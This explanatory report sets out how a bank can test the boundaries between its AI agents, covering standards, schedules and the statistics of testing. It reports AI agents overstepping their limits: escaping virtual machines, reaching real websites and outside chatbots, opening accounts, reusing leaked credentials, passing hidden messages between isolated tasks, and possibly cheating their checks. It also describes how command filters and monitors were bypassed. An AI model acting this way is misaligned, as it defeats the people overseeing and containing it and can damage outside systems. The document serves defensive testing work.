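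After the tests, IBM's team asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's developers considered a user who adds the tag to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub shows users a formatted version of each bug report, which can hide instructions in the raw text that the assistant reads, so users may be consenting to instructions they can't see.

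The same developers limited the assistant to a list of permitted commands and checked for forbidden ones by matching text. Some permitted commands have little-known features that start other programs. The filter also skipped the forbidden list whenever a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. In general, a command filter is not an isolation boundary, so the bank should test containment as though the filter didn't exist.

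The developers also trusted the existing cloud infrastructure because it had hosted other applications safely. Those applications had a fixed set of functions, but an agent writes and runs new code in response to whatever it reads, so an outsider can gain control of a program that the rest of the infrastructure trusts. The monitoring looked for suspicious activity from external addresses, but the agent's requests came from an internal one.

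The agent platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Users could perhaps have made their own agents safer, but they could not delete another user's leftover files or add a firewall to the platform's containers.

The paper covers only two products, and one team chose, tested and described them. It doesn't give the number of attempts, failures or days spent, so readers can't tell how hard the products were to break. It describes the testers' access and the test environment only for the GitHub assistant. It reports that the team disclosed the findings to those responsible, but it doesn't report a retest. The testers didn't try to get from the agents that locate bugs to the agents that write fixes, so the results are much weaker evidence about boundaries between agents in one system than about boundaries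 around agents and between users' data.

To see whether things had improved, the team examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had many more layers of defence, including containers for its tools. But its main session still ran outside any sandbox by default, and its permission rules were spread over several levels with a complicated order of precedence, which makes mistakes likely. These findings are useful to anyone testing OpenClaw, but they can't show whether the two products from 2025 improved.

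### Agents that belong to different organisations

The bank can authorise tests of its own five agents, but some of the agents they deal with may belong to someone else. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The tiers indicate who is in a position to run which tests, but legal permission must still come from a contract or the system's owner.

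Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, so it can put the whole system in a test environment, take over any agent and see what happens to the others. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system because agents that are safe individually can still fail together. They suggest starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, then making the setting more realistic. They also suggest introducing faults where agents interact, such as a corrupted message or a missing agent, and measuring whether the system stops the fault from spreading.

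Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under an agreed set of rules. Suppose the credit bureau replaces its ordinary service with an agent, and the bank's credit agent negotiates with it. The bank can still run containment tests on its own agent, but it can't take over the bureau's agent or inspect its code, so neither side can test the combined system alone. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement require joint exercises in a shared test environment. For example, the bureau could give its own agent hostile instructions while both organisations watch whether the bank's agents act on them or pass them on. Each side normally keeps its own logs, so the two should agree beforehand on a common identifier for each run. Otherwise they may be unable to work out which message caused what.

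If the bureau refuses, the bank can build imitations of the bureau's agents and test against those. These tests are less convincing because their results depend on the bank's guesses about how the real agents work. The tier can also apply within a single company, since Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it has its own authority. For example, a loan department may need the card department's consent before it attacks a shared database.

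In an open environment, agents meet strangers with no shared rules, as the bank's research agent does whenever it exchanges messages with an unknown company's agent. The bank has no right to attack that agent, but its testers can play the stranger in an adversarial test, or play the research agent's model in a containment test. Reid and colleagues point out that a test can show that another party's agent has some ability, but can't rule out an ability that the agent has a reason to hide. Containment testing is especially valuable here because it assumes that a stranger's agent has already taken over the research agent, so the bank doesn't need to know what strangers' agents can do.

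It is easy to put a system in the wrong tier. Some applicants will send an AI browser or a personal agent to fill in the intake forms, though the bank may think of intake as a tool for humans. Intake then deals with agents that the bank doesn't govern, and the written scope should treat it that way.

### What the payment card standard requires

Companies tested isolation long before they had AI agents. PCI DSS protects the cardholder data environment, which includes the systems that store, process or transmit card data. Many companies use segmentation, such as firewalls between parts of a network, to cut this environment off from everything else. The standard then requires a penetration test of the segmentation itself, at least yearly for most companies and after any change to it. The tester has to show that:

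- the test covered every segmentation control in use
- those controls work, and isolate the card environment from all systems that the company considers out of scope
- any isolation between systems with different security levels works too.

The tester must be qualified and organisationally independent, but can be an employee. Version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the PCI Security Standards Council invited suggestions for a revision in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) and asked whether any requirements needed to change because of AI.

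Much of this applies to agents, starting with the assumed compromise. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "adequate network segmentation" in the PCI DSS?* (2014) counts a system as out of scope only if an attacker who took it over still couldn't affect the security of the card environment. The reason is a common pattern in data breaches, which the Council's *Guidance PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation* describes. Attackers first take over a system that the company had considered out of scope, then work their way to the card data. At the bank, attackers could use Research the same way, because it holds little worth stealing and people may neglect its security.

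The standard also requires a provider that hosts many customers either to give them prompt access to run their own external penetration tests or to show them evidence of comparable tests on the infrastructure they use. The bank could ask for a similar clause in its contracts with companies that host its agents.

The standard assumes a single protected zone, which fits agents less well. If payments were the protected zone, a test from out-of-scope systems would cover at most three of the bank's 14 closed directions, those into payments from intake, research and reporting. Credit would be in scope because it has to send approvals to payments, so an attacker who controlled credit could affect payments. The bank needs to protect each agent from the other four, including those it legitimately exchanges messages with.

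The suggested techniques are also too narrow. The standard mentions searching for reachable machines and open network ports to verify that out-of-scope segments have no access. This works well when there should be no connections. In OpenAI's case, every container was supposed to connect to the package repository, so a port scan would have shown what the designers intended. The bank's testers have to examine what an agent can do through each permitted connection, including what its messages can get another agent to do.

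## Using AI agents as testers and keeping the test contained

The bank's two penetration testers have 20 working days. AI agents can do some of the same work every night for much less money, and they can try many more routes. But an agent good enough to get past the bank's boundaries may also get out of the test. In July 2026, agents in evaluations at two testing organisations reached real systems on the internet.

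### How capable the tester should be

A script is enough for the bank's 114 blocked cells, because somebody has already written down what to try. Finding routes that nobody wrote down takes more ability, and here a weak tester can be misleading. Suppose there is a route from research to credit's data that research's own model would find in one run out of 1,000, and an older model in one run out of 100,000. In 1,000 test runs, the older model's chance of finding the route at least once is

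$$1 - 0.99999^{1000} \approx 0.01$$

while research's own model would have a chance of about 63%.

If research does 200 runs a day, it reaches 1,000 in five days, so a bank that tested with the older model would probably get a clean result and then suffer a breach within a week.

Testing with research's own model still leaves a 37% chance of missing the route, and getting this down to 5% would take about 3,000 runs. Giving the tester some advantages is more efficient. Research normally has no reason to look for a way into credit's data, so telling the tester to look for one should raise its success rate a lot. Giving it the source code should help too.

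*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) also recommends testing protections against the agents they have to contain. The recommendation is for benchmarks of hacking ability, where an agent may find it easier to break out of the container than to solve the task.

A new model can also differ from older ones in how long it keeps trying. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its previous models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model often kept going and looked for ways to act outside it. A test in which a previous model stayed inside the sandbox would have been poor evidence that the newer one would do the same.

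The bank can buy a tester as capable as its own agents. A company that develops the most capable models has nothing stronger to test its strongest model with, and can only compensate by giving the tester more attempts, more information and better starting positions.

### From a goal to a permanent test

At the bank, automated boundary testing could work like this:

1. Build a copy of the system with made-up customers, and put a new random dummy key where payments keeps its real one.
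2. Give a tester agent a starting position and a goal. It might start with a terminal in research's container, under research's account, and have to report the value of the dummy key.
3. Make 20 attempts, each in a fresh copy and with a limit of 5 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).
4. Have a separate program, outside the copy and out of the tester's reach, compare the reported value with the real one.
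5. If they match, replay the tester's recorded commands in another fresh copy without the model. Remove commands until only the necessary ones are left.
6. Turn these into a script. It should reach the key before the repair and get a refusal afterwards.

The script is then a regression test, which checks that a repaired fault hasn't come back, and the bank can run it every night for almost nothing. It covers only the route the tester found, so the bank still needs its broader marker tests.

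If one attempt out of 20 reaches the key, the boundary has failed. Reporting this as a 95% block rate would be misleading, because an attacker can also try 20 times. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result and the spread as well as the average, as the same agent can get very different results on the same task.

Companies already sell testers of this kind. Amazon Web Services describes its own in *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation*. It starts with a baseline scan, maps the application, and writes new test tasks based on what it has found. Some of its agents then confirm the findings by exploiting them, and others rank them by severity.

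AWS promotes the product in its guidance but acknowledges a gap. The product starts from a standard list of common weaknesses, and AWS says people should add scenarios for hostile instructions that pass from agent to agent, corrupted agent memory and ways around human approval. These are some of the bank's main worries about its internal boundaries, so the bank would still have to write many of the tests itself.

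### OpenAI's tests of its own training environment

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tightened its research environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) says that the company paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened and attacked its defences. The company was also investing in automation that would use its models to test the boundaries continuously.

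Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, called the upgrades made after July insufficient. On September 20, a research model that was getting nowhere with a search task reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of name lookups. OpenAI then paused all use of its strongest models with tools, including training and evaluation, until October 1. The lookup test, one of the routine egress tests, might well have found the gap.

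Before resuming, OpenAI had to repair the gap and run more attack tests. It published an account of the tests, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23. *Agent是关不住的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅), gives a detailed summary.

OpenAI organised its strongest models into teams, whose members could try different approaches or build on each other's discoveries. The teams had three goals: send a request to an outside server that OpenAI controlled, cross an internal security boundary to reach resources, and exchange information with an agent that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and information about possible weaknesses. It ran the tests in a copy of the research environment, with monitoring and checks that could pause them, and the cloud provider helped supervise. The tests used hundreds of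 billions of tokens in total.

DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) describes findings in three classes:

- Virtual machines. Agents combined software flaws to escape from lightweight virtual machines and run code on the underlying host.
- Internet access. Agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave the training environment some limited connection to the internet.
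- Communication across isolated tasks. Agents passed made-up secrets between virtual machines that had no network connection or shared writable files. They used hardware and caches that the machines had in common, and most of these channels were slow and hard to use.

Some tests started from the assumption that an agent had already escaped its sandbox, evaded monitoring and taken control of the host. Like the bank's containment tests, these tests prevent one strong layer from hiding a weak one behind it. Agents in these tests still got limited internet access through internal services.

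The repairs included software patches, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring. OpenAI also worked with the developers of three open-source sandbox tools, Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker, to fix flaws that the tests had found. These fixes also benefit the many other companies that use the tools. gVisor needed a fix even though it did well in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison.

OpenAI is reporting on itself here. Neither article gives the total number of findings or the number of failed attempts, so it is hard to tell how strong the environment was. In most of the communication tests, researchers told the agents where to look or how to encode their messages, so these tests are weak evidence of what agents would find without help.

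Some risks remained when training resumed. The infrastructure still needed outside connections to run and monitor experiments, and any of them could contain a weakness. OpenAI added checks to detect attempts to use the hidden channels, which is weaker protection than closing them. Continued testing found markedly fewer new problems, but OpenAI acknowledged, according to Huxiu, that more capable models may find undiscovered flaws.

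According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the company's strongest models now test the containment continually, and frontier training has no live internet access. OpenAI also uses the results of its attack tests to help decide whether further training and evaluation are safe. This may be the most useful change, because the evaluations continued after staff first saw the agents' message board.

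### Blind spots, false successes and cost

Repeated runs of the same model can miss the same thing each time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a given model will never try using folder names to pass messages. Another 1,000 runs of that model can't reduce the chance of missing this channel below 30%. Adding a second model with an independent 30% chance of missing it could reduce the combined chance to 9%. But models are trained on much of the same text, so the real figure is probably between 9% and 30%.

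Abdelnabi and colleagues raise this problem for agents that write benchmark tasks for other agents. They recommend varying the models, training data, tools and randomness settings. A bank can't vary the training data, but it can use models from two developers and ask a person to suggest unusual places to look.

OpenAI is trying something similar. On November 2, it announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would join its next round of tests and bring different expertise and approaches. But the researchers will use OpenAI's models, so some blind spots may remain.

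This makes the drop in new findings at OpenAI hard to interpret. The repairs may have removed most of the weaknesses, or the testers may have run out of the kinds they can find. OpenAI could learn more by planting new harmless weaknesses and counting how many its agents find, as the bank did with its human testers. Planted weaknesses could also reveal a tester agent that withholds findings, unless it recognises the planted ones.

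False successes are common enough that the bank should never accept an agent's own report. Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a program to test some software for bugs. The program crashes because of its own bug, but the agent blames the software, and the benchmark counts the crash as a discovery. At the bank, a tester agent might start a practice copy of the payment service inside research's container, lose track of it after several hours, and later report that research can reach the payment service. The separate program would reject this report because the practice copy doesn't contain the right key.

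The tester might also cheat by reading the answer from the program that checks it. To detect this, the bank can plant a marker alongside the checking program. If the marker turns up in the tester's files or answers, the attempt doesn't count as a successful attack on payments. The bank should still investigate urgently, because the tester has got out of its environment.

The cost of testing depends mostly on how hard the testers try. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $600,000. The bank's 20 attempts at 5 million tokens each would cost $200, so a full round testing five goals from each of its five agents would cost $5,000. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. At that rate, monitoring would add about $1,000. Specialists' time could easily cost more than the tokens or the monitoring,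 because someone has to investigate and repair each confirmed finding.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using the budget as a rough measure of security, though not a guarantee of it. For example, an evaluator might treat an environment as effectively secure if agents have spent $10,000 without compromising it. This is a poor standard for the payments agent, because an attacker who expects to steal $1 million can afford to spend more than $10,000.

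### How two evaluations reached real systems

Irregular is a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that does similar work. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) described what happened during tests at both. In each case, the testers had reduced some of the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do.

| | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
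| Intended internet access | None | Open, so that agents could download tools |
| Problem | A misconfiguration connected the test to the internet | Instructions didn't say how agents could use the internet |
| Start of the evaluation | Not given | July 25 |
| Detection | Not given | July 28 |
| Containment | Paused the evaluations, time not given | Within about an hour of detection |
| Notice to OpenAI | July 29 | August 3 |

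In an exercise at Irregular, an OpenAI model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional target, and it was told it had no internet access. The target's name happened to match a real website's. The model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. It seems to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account.

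AISI's agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond this scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside providers and used a credential that another lab's agent had left in public. It also made a server in its own environment reachable from the internet, with attack code on it. The server didn't work as intended, and OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone's system contacted it.

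AISI considers the missing rules about internet use a possible contributing cause. The activity was contained within an hour of being noticed, but the evaluation had already been running for about three days.

Clearer instructions might have helped at AISI but would probably have done little at Irregular, where the model mistook its target for the permitted one. Blocking the network would have prevented the break-in regardless of the model's mistake.

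### Safeguards for a test run

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* is a good place to start. It points out that an agent under test really will call the tools and send the emails that an attack tells it to. The two July events and the failed stop on September 20 suggest some additions:

| Safeguard | Check before the run | AWS's guidance |
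|---|---|---|
| No unintended egress | Requests and name lookups fail to reach an outside server that the bank owns | Separate the networks, but no check before each run |
| Dedicated credentials | Production services reject every key in the test environment | Included, with new credentials after each round |
| Copied agent state | Test agents have their own memory and files, with no real customers' data | Included |
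| Written limits | Instructions list the permitted systems, destinations and uses | In-scope and excluded systems listed |
| Live monitoring | A deliberate forbidden request alerts the person on call | Review the logs after each round |
| Stop order | The order ends a harmless job that is busy making requests | Not mentioned |

The egress check should run automatically from inside the tester's environment, and the test should start only if every attempt to connect out fails. The check takes seconds and would very likely have caught Irregular's misconfiguration. The bank should also give its fictional targets names that can't exist on the public internet, using an ending that internet standards reserve for this, such as ".test".

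The bank should create credentials for each round and revoke them afterwards, including any the agents made for themselves. At AISI, one lab's agent left a credential in public and another lab's model picked it up.

Testing on a copy of the agent's state protects customers as well as data. If the tester plants a hostile note in the live credit agent's memory, that note could influence real loan decisions weeks later. The bank should therefore copy state in one direction only, from production into the test, and delete the copy at the end instead of merging anything back.

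Written limits should cover what an agent may do with each permission. For a test with some internet access, the bank might permit downloads from three named websites and forbid the agent to open accounts, use credentials it finds there, or make anything reachable from outside. An agent can still ignore or misunderstand these rules, so the proxy should enforce as many as it can.

Monitoring has to run outside the tester's environment, where the tester can't switch it off, and someone has to be available to act on alerts at night. AWS's review of the logs afterwards helps find subtle violations, but by then an agent may have been attacking a real website for hours.

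The stop order needs a test because it can fail during a real incident. On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a reviewer confirmed it, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* called this a failure of the kill switch. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later, counted from the first unauthorised connection according to DIGIT, but from the reviewer's confirmation according to Huxiu.

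By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the delay may come before the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something. If staff couldn't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they were supposed to pause the activity. Under these targets, an agent could have about an hour before being paused, even if everything worked.

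Stopping the model also doesn't necessarily stop programs it has already started. The bank's stop order should therefore cut the network connection, end every process in the test environment and revoke the credentials. To test the order, the bank runs a harmless program that contacts an internal server every second. The bank then gives the order and checks when the last request arrives. The program should also start a second program, since a stop order could easily miss that one.

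### Realism and safety

A test with real connections can reveal faults that a completely sealed test would miss, but it can also do real damage. AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it. It could have loaded common tools in advance instead, but it would have learned less about how agents find unusual ones. OpenAI now uses a large stored copy of web pages to train its models to search and browse. This avoids attacks on real websites, but agents found a way to communicate between tasks through one of the offline system's caches.

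A realistic test may also require a tester with fewer safeguards, so that it won't refuse to attack, but then the environment alone must contain it. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the system being tested. For the bank, this means putting the whole copy inside a second boundary, such as a separate cloud account with no route to production or the internet. Where possible, the second boundary should use different technology from the first, because a flaw in firewall software shared by both could open both.

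AWS suggests testing each path between two agents separately before testing the full chain. This also reduces the risk, because the bank can fix simple faults before it runs a tester agent against all five agents at once.

The bank can then let tester agents explore only in the sealed copy. When an agent finds a route, a person turns it into a harmless script, such as one that tries to read a marker from credit's log, and runs it in production. This shows whether the real system has the same weakness without giving a capable and persistent agent access to it. Faults that exist only in production, such as the reporting agent's lost proxy rule, won't appear in the copy, so the nightly scripts still have to check for them.

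## How often to test and what a pass proves

A test result describes the system at the moment of the test and becomes less reliable over time. Suppose four of the bank's 114 blocked cells break in a typical year, at random moments. If a test tonight correctly finds all 114 blocked, the chance that they are all still blocked is about 99% tomorrow, 37% after 90 days and 2% after a year.

### Changes that should trigger a test

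Boundaries mostly break because somebody changes something. FINOS's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warns that deployed systems frequently diverge from approved designs, and that the risk grows when coding agents write the software. Each kind of change tends to endanger particular boundaries, so the bank can match it to particular tests:

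| Change | What may go wrong | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It finds routes that the old model missed | Hostile text sent to the agent; tester agents that use the new model |
| New prompt | It contains a secret, or leads the agent to pass on too much | Search of the prompt for credentials; hostile text sent to this agent, while watching the agents it writes to |
| New or updated tool | It runs outside the sandbox or carries its own credentials | File, network and permission tests through this tool |
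| New agent | It inherits access from the agent that developers copied | Every cell with the new agent as source or target; marker tests |
| Changed permission | It grants more than intended, or completes a chain of permitted flows | Every cell from this agent; a new count of the chains |
| New or updated shared service | It opens a hidden channel | Marker tests from every agent, with and without logging in |
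| New sandbox version | It resets a default setting | Privilege, resource, egress, file, clean-up and fail-closed tests |

A new prompt needs few tests because no prompt can change a firewall rule. Sandbox updates are much rarer than prompt edits but can affect almost everything.

The bank should run these tests in staging before a change goes live and in production right afterwards, because some faults, like the reporting agent's lost proxy rule, exist only in production. It should also run them after incidents and after near misses, such as an agent repeatedly requesting a file it isn't allowed to read.

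Synack, which sells penetration tests, advises companies in its guide *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements* to document how they decide whether a change is significant. This is useful because the people making a change usually think it is minor. But ten minor permission changes can together create an open route, so the bank also needs tests on fixed dates.

Some changes happen without any action by the bank. *Response to Consultation*, by ZioSec, a company that tests the security of agents, points out that tools and plugins often come from public registries and update outside an institution's process for approving changes. The bank can keep each component at a set version where the supplier allows it. A nightly script can also record the model versions, prompts, tool lists, permissions and software versions, compare them with the previous night's, and start the matching tests if anything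 differs. The script won't detect a change to a model if the supplier keeps the same version name.

### A more capable model

Replacing the research agent's model doesn't change any firewall rule or database role. The scripted tests already assume an attacker who can run any command in the container, so their results still hold. However, if a tester searched for a route and didn't find one, that result is now out of date.

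In the earlier example, a stronger model finds a route to credit's data 100 times as often as a weaker one. Upgrading research to the stronger model would therefore cut the average time to find that route from 500 days to five.

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the June draft that FINOS and ZioSec commented on, notes that some agents have proved capable of actions nobody designed or expected. It therefore lists an institution's changing understanding of what its AI can do among the things to reassess.

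The bank should also retest when a much more capable model becomes available, even if its own agents still use an older one. Attackers can use the new model to write hostile loan documents or look for weaknesses in the bank's software. A reasonable trigger is the release of any model that would clearly make a better tester agent than the bank's current one.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a boundary breaks at a random moment, tests run every *T* days, and each test independently finds the break with probability *d*. The next test is *T*/2 days away on average. Finding the break takes 1/*d* tests on average, so the bank also has to wait *T* days another 1/*d* − 1 times. The expected time to discovery is

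$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With *d* = 0.8 and 200 loan applications a day, this gives:

| Interval between tests | Expected time to discovery | Applications handled in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 274 days | 55,000 |
| 90 days | 68 days | 13,500 |
| One day | 18 hours | 150 |

Frequency matters more than quality here. A perfect yearly test would take about 183 days on average to find a break, while a daily test that catches the break only 20% of the time would take four and a half. But testing more than once a day would gain little. Hourly tests would save about 17 hours, and if the bank then needs five days to repair the boundary, speeding up the repair would help more.

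Tests run after each change can find a break sooner than the formula predicts, because the break no longer happens at a random time relative to the tests. If the bank runs the egress tests an hour after every server move, it finds a proxy rule lost in the move within an hour or so, whatever *T* is.

The formula can also be far too optimistic, because it assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding a break. In practice, a script usually finds the same kinds of breaks every time it runs. One that tries to open credit's tables with research's account will always detect a faulty database role, but never a database password in a log. Suppose the nightly scripts always find 80% of breaks and always miss the other 20%. After five nights, independent tests with *d* = 0.8 would have missed only 0.03% of breaks, but these scripts will still miss 20%, however long they run. Nightly tests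 could have missed the failure of OpenAI's July 2026 repair in the same way, because tests of the old routes could have kept passing while agents used new ones.

The bank needs a different kind of test for those breaks. If a yearly penetration test has a 50% chance of finding each one, they take 548 days on average. The average over all breaks is then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 548 \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

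Running the scripts every hour would reduce this by less than half a day. A second penetration test each year, equally good and independent of the first, would reduce it to about 55 days.

### What clean trials show

Some failures happen only in a fraction of runs. For example, intake may occasionally put an account number in the company name that it sends to research. Suppose the bank feeds intake 300 made-up applications and no account number gets through. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the leak rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

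$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%, or two leaks a day at 200 applications a day. To lower the limit to one leak a year, the bank would need about 219,000 clean trials.

The rule also requires independent trials that resemble real applications. If the bank made up only 30 applications and ran each ten times, it may have learned little more than 30 trials would show, and the limit could be close to 10%. Similarly, 300 identical attempts to get through a firewall provide about as much evidence as one. The count starts again from zero when the model or prompt changes.

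The bank should set the number of trials and the passing result in advance, as the Financial Stability Board recommends for performance thresholds in general. If the true leak rate is 1%, a batch of 300 trials will show no leaks about 5% of the time. A team that starts a new batch after every leak would have about an even chance of getting a batch with no leaks within 14 attempts.

Even a properly run batch of tests gives no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who adapts. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a hidden instruction, and ten of them work every time. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 74% chance of finding none of the ten. In that case, the rule of three puts the average success rate below 1%, which is correct because the true average is 0.1%. But an attacker can change the wording after each refusal, and once they find one of the ten, they can reuse it and succeed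 every time. To test against this kind of attacker, the bank needs testers who also adapt, and it should report how hard they tried instead of a leak rate.

### False alarms

Suppose each of the 114 nightly tests has a 0.1% chance of reporting a failure when the boundary is fine, perhaps because of a slow network. The expected number of false alarms is

$$114 \times 365 \times 0.001 \approx 42 \text{ a year}$$

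With four real breaks a year, only about one alert in 12 is real. Hourly tests would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year for the same four breaks. People who receive that many will probably start dismissing them without looking, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Repeating a failed test and sending an alert only if it fails again would reduce false alarms to about one every 24 years, if they are independent, but it would also hide intermittent faults. If a firewall lets one connection in ten through, a single repeat would miss the fault 90% of the time. The bank should therefore keep the first result on record and repeat the test 20 times, which gives an 88% chance of seeing the fault again.

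Sorting alerts by what happened also helps. If a request that should have been refused timed out instead, someone can look at it in the morning. If research could read credit's marker, the alert should wake someone up, because a slow network can't cause that. The bank should also group alerts by control. When the database server is down, every test that checks for a refusal from it fails at once, and the team needs one alert instead of dozens.

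### What laws and standards require

Rules for the financial sector set some minimum intervals, though generally for whole systems or for card data and not for boundaries between agents:

| Rule | What it covers | Longest interval | Also after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, most companies | Segmentation around card data | 12 months | Yes |
| PCI DSS, service providers | The same segmentation | 6 months | Yes |
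| PCI DSS, providers that host many customers | Separation between customers | 6 months | Not stated |
| DORA | Critical systems and services | 1 year | Yes |
| DORA, selected institutions | Threat-led penetration test | 3 years, which the authority can change | Not stated |
| FSB guidance | Any use of AI | None, as each institution decides | Yes |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) gives the interval for service providers. WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments*, a copy of a requirement in version 4.0.1, adds a separate test of whether customers are isolated from one another. That requirement is the closest match to the separation between the bank's copies of intake.

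The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms' technology. According to *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, firms must test critical systems at least once a year and after larger changes, incidents and upgrades. In a threat-led penetration test, testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the institution. Article 26 of the law, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires these tests to run on live systems and cover several or all of the institution's critical functions.

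The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) calls for at least 12 weeks of active attack in these tests, and limits them to institutions for which authorities consider them justified. Most of the institution's staff don't know that a test is under way, so the test also shows whether the security team notices an attack. If the testers get stuck, the institution can, with the authority's agreement, give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system. The bank could propose a terminal in research's container as a leg-up, which would turn part of the exercise into a containment test.

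A test every three years is far too infrequent to rely on for finding broken boundaries. With *d* = 0.8, a broken boundary would go undiscovered for 821 days on average, and the bank may have replaced every model several times by then.

Supervisors' guidance on AI is newer and less specific. The FSB's June draft says institutions should decide how often to test based on the importance and risk of each use, and take recent changes into account. It also warns that an agent with an unimportant job can have access to a lot of sensitive data. The bank therefore shouldn't test research less often just because its work seems minor.

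The FSB published its final guidance on October 15, 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises it as 12 voluntary practices, one of which is to test, assess and monitor AI systems regularly. In one case study, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that in the final version the FSB asks for closer human oversight of higher-risk agents than it did in the draft, and for clear triggers that make an agent seek approval. Allowing an agent to skip approval should also trigger tests.

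Singapore's central bank issued AI risk guidelines on October 7. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents, and their oversight and risk management requirements take effect a year later. A bank with business in Singapore should check its testing schedule against them before then.

### The case for continuous testing

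ZioSec wants the FSB to expect continuous, automated attack tests of high-risk agents, in addition to tests at the start and after every material change. It mainly argues that an agent can change whenever anyone in its supply chain changes something, so the time between assessments is a risk. The discovery formula supports this argument.

ZioSec sells this kind of testing, so it would benefit if regulators agreed. It also cites unnamed industry estimates that most of the places where attackers could target companies' agents remain untested. Its argument about unannounced changes is still good, but it supports running cheap nightly scripts at least as strongly as buying more attack tests.

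A full round of tester agents costs the bank about $6,000 in tokens and monitoring, or $2.2 million a year if run every night and $72,000 if run every month. On a system that hasn't changed, another round with the same model will mostly repeat earlier searches and miss the same flaws. The scripts cost almost nothing to run, but people have to deal with the alerts. If each false alarm takes an hour to handle, running the scripts nightly takes about 42 hours of staff time a year, and running them hourly takes about 1,000, or roughly half of a full-time job.

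Monitoring can cover some of the time between rounds. ZioSec says that most of the serious agent failures it sees in testing first appear in intermediate steps, such as unexpected tool calls, well before anything shows in the final output. If research starts calling a tool it has never used, the bank can start a round of tests that day instead of waiting for the end of the month.

The bank should therefore run its scripts every night and use tester agents every month and after important changes. A company that replaces its models every week would need tester agents more often.

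### A schedule for the bank

| When | Tests | Where |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's container starts | A few forbidden and permitted actions, with no work until the results are right | Production |
| Every night | All 120 cells, the cells between copies, egress and marker tests, and a comparison of versions and settings with the previous night's | Production |
| Every month | One full round of tester agents | Sealed copy |
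| Every month | Clean-up, resource limit and fail-closed tests | Staging |
| Every quarter | 300 new trials for each message type that could leak customer data, and paired-run tests of shared services | Staging |
| Every quarter | A comparison of the inventory with the connections that agents actually make | Production |
| Every year | A penetration test of 20 working days, and a review of the assumed attackers and risk scores | Sealed copy, with made-up customers in production |
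| Every three years | A threat-led penetration test, if the authorities select the bank | Production |
| A change, incident or near miss | The matching tests | Staging, then production |

The penetration test should start from different agents each year. The 20-day plan left no time for the payments and reporting agents, so the next test should start from those two.

Splitting the 20 days into two ten-day tests would make little difference to the average discovery time. If the full test has a 50% chance of finding a break, each half has about a 29% chance, and the average falls only from 548 days to 532. The main advantage of splitting is that the bank can schedule the second test after a major change, such as a new credit model.

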